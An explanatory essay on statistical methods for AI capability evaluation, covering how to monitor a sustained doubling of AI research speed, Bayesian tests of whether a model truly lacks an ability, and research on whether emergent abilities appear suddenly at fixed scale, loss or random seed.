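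Such comparisons save a lot of testing, and they are often more precise than separate measurements because the models attempt the same tasks. However, any mistake in judging the reference model carries over to the new model. Small differences can also add up if each new model is compared only with the previous one. If each of five successive models were 10% better than the last, a difference too small to notice, the fifth would be 61% better than the original reference.

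Anthropic's threshold for AI research is crossed when AI causes progress to go twice as fast for a sustained period. The Opus 5 card says that the model does not cross this threshold and is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The second claim supports the first but does not prove it, because AI could double the speed of research without replacing any researchers.

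The threshold is hard to monitor because the acceleration must be "sustained." Suppose a twofold acceleration also doubled the pace of METR's trend, from about four doublings a year to eight. With the scatter assumed in the previous section and a similar rate of new models, a developer who waited for proof would have had the acceleration for roughly seven to ten months before reaching an 80% chance of detecting the change.

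Outsiders can check these judgements only in part. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using evidence that included a nonpublic supplement with some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards, but argued that the process behind such decisions was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

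An interval for the acceleration would make the judgement easier to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates that AI has made its research 1.4 times as fast. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the probability that the true figure is above the threshold of 2 is 4%, and acting makes sense if a miss is more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the probability is 16%, and acting makes sense if a miss is more than 5.4 times as bad. Greater uncertainty can justify more caution even when the estimate stays the same. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a similar reason for one of its risk judgements, citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

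## Is an ability absent or only rare, and does it appear at a fixed scale?

The claim that a model can't do a task is exact, because it means that the model's success rate is zero. Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence for it. A model with a 26% success rate would still fail ten independent attempts in a row 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

The claim that a model lacks an ability is almost always false if it means that the model's success rate is exactly zero. A language model that samples from a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can produce the right answer by chance. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 65,000 would produce a given five-token answer about once in 10^24 attempts. A spike at zero therefore has to represent all success rates too small to matter.

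### Ten failures and two slabs

Ten failures in ten attempts are certain if the success rate is zero. Otherwise, their probability depends on the slab, the prior over nonzero success rates. Under a uniform slab it is 1/11, so the Bayes factor in favor of a zero rate (BF01) is 11. Starting from even odds, this gives a 92% probability that the ability is absent, which matches the result from Haldane's formula.

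The uniform slab describes rare abilities poorly. Under it, a model that can do the task at all has a 50% chance of a success rate above 50%, and only a 0.1% chance of a success rate below 0.1%. Ten failures seem informative mainly because this slab makes successes likely.

A Beta(0.1, 1) slab has density 0.1 × θ^(−0.9), where θ is the success rate. Half of its probability lies below one in a thousand and about a fifth lies above 10%, so it allows for abilities that are merely rare. Ten failures then have a probability of 75%, which gives a BF01 of 1.3 and a 57% probability that the ability is absent. Here is how the two slabs compare as failures accumulate without a single success:

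| Failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | BF01, uniform slab | BF01, Beta(0.1, 1) slab | Probability of "absent", Beta(0.1, 1) slab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 11 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 101 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,001 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 100,001 | 3.3 | 77% |

Under the second slab, doubling the Bayes factor takes about a thousand times as many attempts. Needing more attempts is reasonable up to a point, because 100,000 failures are only weak evidence against a rate of one in a million. But this slab puts a tenth of its probability on rates below one in ten billion, where "rare" and "absent" usually mean the same thing in practice. An evaluator who can name the smallest rate that matters should compare zero with that rate instead of with the whole slab.

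Suppose the lowest success rate that matters is one in a thousand, because someone could automate a thousand attempts and would then have a 63% chance of at least one success. Ten failures favour a rate of zero over one in a thousand by only 1.01 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 takes 2,302 failures. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 2,995, which also brings the 95% upper bound below one in a thousand. One genuine success would refute the claim that the rate is zero, but a scoring program that wrongly passes one answer in a thousand would report false successes as often as a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate would produce real ones.

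Multiple-choice questions make small differences much harder to detect. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average, so the exact claim that a model lacks the ability becomes "the rate of correct answers is 25%". A test needs about 750,000 questions before the gap between 25% and 25.1% equals two standard errors.

### A prior from earlier benchmarks

An evaluator can also base the slab on how other models and tasks turned out. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, do something similar to predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. They start with 11,251 earlier results, each for one system on one benchmark, and average the success rates for each model, giving every benchmark equal weight. For models with too little history, they use the overall average of 0.507. The average,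 m, becomes the mean of a Beta prior that carries as much weight as two observations. After s successes in n attempts, the predicted rate is

$$\frac{2m+s}{2+n}$$

The starting mean, m, soon has little effect on this prediction. After 31 outcomes, changing m from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the prediction by less than 5 percentage points. In a test on 79 combinations of system and benchmark, starting from the averages of earlier results did no better overall than starting at 0.5.

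The Bayes factor for a rate of zero (BF01) is much more sensitive to the prior mean m than the predicted rate is. With m = 0.5, the prior is exactly the uniform slab. If earlier models averaged 5% on comparably hard tasks, m would be 0.05. After 31 failures, changing m from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the predicted rate from 3.0% to 0.3%, but it lowers BF01 from 32 to only 1.4.

Using this method for rare abilities would also require changing how it treats zeros. Ergun and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to each earlier result, so 0 successes in 20 counts as a rate of 2.4%. This is sensible for their purpose but would hide a true rate of one in a thousand. A better approach would be to fit the whole distribution of earlier rates, using results from many attempts per task.

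### Jumps that depend on the metric

Small success rates are central to the dispute over emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they list the scale at which many abilities appeared. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above near-zero performance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters failed and the one with 540 billion succeeded, so the ability could have appeared anywhere between those sizes, a nearly ninefold range.

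Wei and colleagues say that better data could make an ability appear in smaller models, and they don't claim that it needs one specific scale. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) goes further and treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt taken together. On that definition, a claim about the scale at which an ability appears has to specify all four.

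Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric causes most of the jumps in measured ability. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and three successively larger models get each token right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks much more like a sudden jump.

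"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are measured, using four GPT-3 models and two arithmetic tasks. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. With the original metric but more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. That share is less striking if most of the tasks use those two metrics.

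The argument explains why a curve looks sudden, but a user who needs a perfect answer still sees the jump. Partial credit also doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that some occur on classification tasks with no intermediate steps to score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

### Success rates of one in 100,000

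Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the demanding metric and sampled far more answers. For each question, they let the model try until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts, and divided the successes by the attempts. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000. These rates rose steadily with size, roughly as

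$$P(\text{success})=\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants specific to the task.

The team used the smaller models to predict the largest one's success rate. On a programming benchmark, the prediction was 5.987% and the result was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. That was the best of four predictions made with their most detailed method. The other three had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, which is still good for success rates that were mostly below 5%.

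On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, performance improved faster than the formula predicts. A curve that combines two mechanisms fitted these tasks better, which is unsurprising because it has four parameters instead of two. The curve is also smooth, so it doesn't imply a threshold.

On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded. Each task had 20 questions, so each of these models failed about two million times per task. This puts an upper bound of 1.5 in a million on its average success rate. Under the Beta(0.1, 1) slab, even that many failures favour "absent" by only 4.5 to 1.

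### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed that abilities appear at a fixed loss instead of a fixed model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

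A fixed loss threshold could explain why the appearance scale differs between model families. As an illustration, under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, a model with 5.7 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after 114 billion tokens, while one with 1.5 billion needs about 1.5 trillion. The smaller model would therefore acquire the ability after using more than three times as much compute. (The 2.2 itself doesn't carry over to other text or tokenizers, because losses on different data aren't comparable.)

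Du and colleagues also answer the objection about metrics. On two of the four benchmarks, the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used and where lower is better, improved earlier. But a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 on this score without using the questions at all, by switching from giving the first of four options 100% every time to giving each option 25%. An improvement that ends at 0.75 is therefore not evidence of the ability.

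The agreement between the four benchmarks is limited evidence because they cover only two kinds of test. Two are general examinations, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two are a set of mathematics problems and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues trained 28 more models with up to 6 billion parameters, but none scored clearly above guessing on the four benchmarks, so the evidence for the threshold's location comes from three training runs.

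### The same model with a different seed

If an ability appears at a fixed scale, retraining a model from a different random seed should not change whether it has the ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

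The runs still fell into two groups when the team used a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so the metric alone can't explain the split. There was also something like a fixed minimum size, since none of the smallest models succeeded, and successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. Even if all 200 runs at one size fail, though, up to 1.5% of seeds could still succeed. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a single run gains the ability isn't a good estimate of the minimum.

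Similar groups appeared when a language model with 0.5 billion parameters had its final layers replaced with random values and was trained again 80 times. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored at least about as well as guessing. This result is harder to generalise because the runs shared most of their starting weights, and the unsuccessful group had mainly failed to learn the multiple-choice format.

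Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the 160 and 410 million parameter sizes. The training step at which the ability appeared varied between seeds but was earlier on average in larger models. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failures.

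Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, from the checkpoint just after the jump and copied them into the one just before it. This alone produced much of the improvement. The jump therefore reflects a real change in the model, even though its timing is partly random.

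When only one model is trained at each size, the size at which an ability first appears is unreliable because it depends partly on chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run produces the ability with probability 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% at five increasing sizes. If two laboratories each train one model per size, they will find the first success at the same size only 24% of the time.

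### Testing for a common break

A test of a common threshold has two steps. The researcher first compares a curve that has a break with a smooth one, and then checks whether all the models or tasks break at the same point. For the first step, one formula can cover both kinds of curve:

$$y=g+b\,w\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{(\eta-L)/w}\right)$$

Here y is the score, g is the score from guessing, L is the loss, η is the threshold, b is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below η, and w is the width of the transition. As w approaches zero, the curve becomes flat above η and rises in a straight line below it. Claiming that there is a break means claiming that w is exactly zero.

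The smooth curve differs most from the broken one at the threshold, by b × w × ln 2. If accuracy rises by one percentage point for each 0.01 fall in loss, a width of 0.02 makes a difference of 1.4 points and a width of 0.005 makes a difference of 0.35 points. One of the two examination benchmarks has 14,042 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.37 points near 25% accuracy. The larger width might therefore be detectable, but the smaller one would look like a break. Because the researcher also estimates η from the data, finding the significance cutoff requires simulated data, as it does for a trend with an unknown break date.

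Heavier sampling would help with the mathematics problems, because a checkpoint that got all 1,319 English problems wrong could still have an average success rate of 0.23%. If Hu and colleagues' method showed that success rates were already rising before the loss reached 2.2, that would be evidence against a break. The method doesn't work on the examinations, because guessing succeeds too often.

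For the second step, the researcher fits all the runs with one shared threshold η and again with a separate η for each run. An F-test or a Bayes factor can compare the two fits, but it must treat each run as one unit because checkpoints from the same run share errors. If the true thresholds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the error in each estimate is 0.03, a test at the 5% level would detect the variation only 45% of the time with three runs, but over 99% of the time with thirty. A difference of 0.05 matters because, under Besiroglu and colleagues' law at 20 tokens per parameter, lowering the loss from 2.20 to 2.15 takes more than twice as much compute.

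Results across seeds give reason to doubt that loss alone determines when an ability appears. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the training losses formed a single smooth cluster, while the examination losses formed separate clusters. Runs with nearly the same training loss may therefore have differed in ability. Plotting each run's examination loss against its training loss would show whether they did.

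The Pythia runs could provide a more direct test if a researcher recorded the loss at which each one learns to continue the repeated sequence. If the threshold is fixed, those losses should agree within measurement error across seeds and model sizes. If a run's loss fell well below the level at which other runs succeeded and it still never learned the task, that would also count against a fixed threshold.
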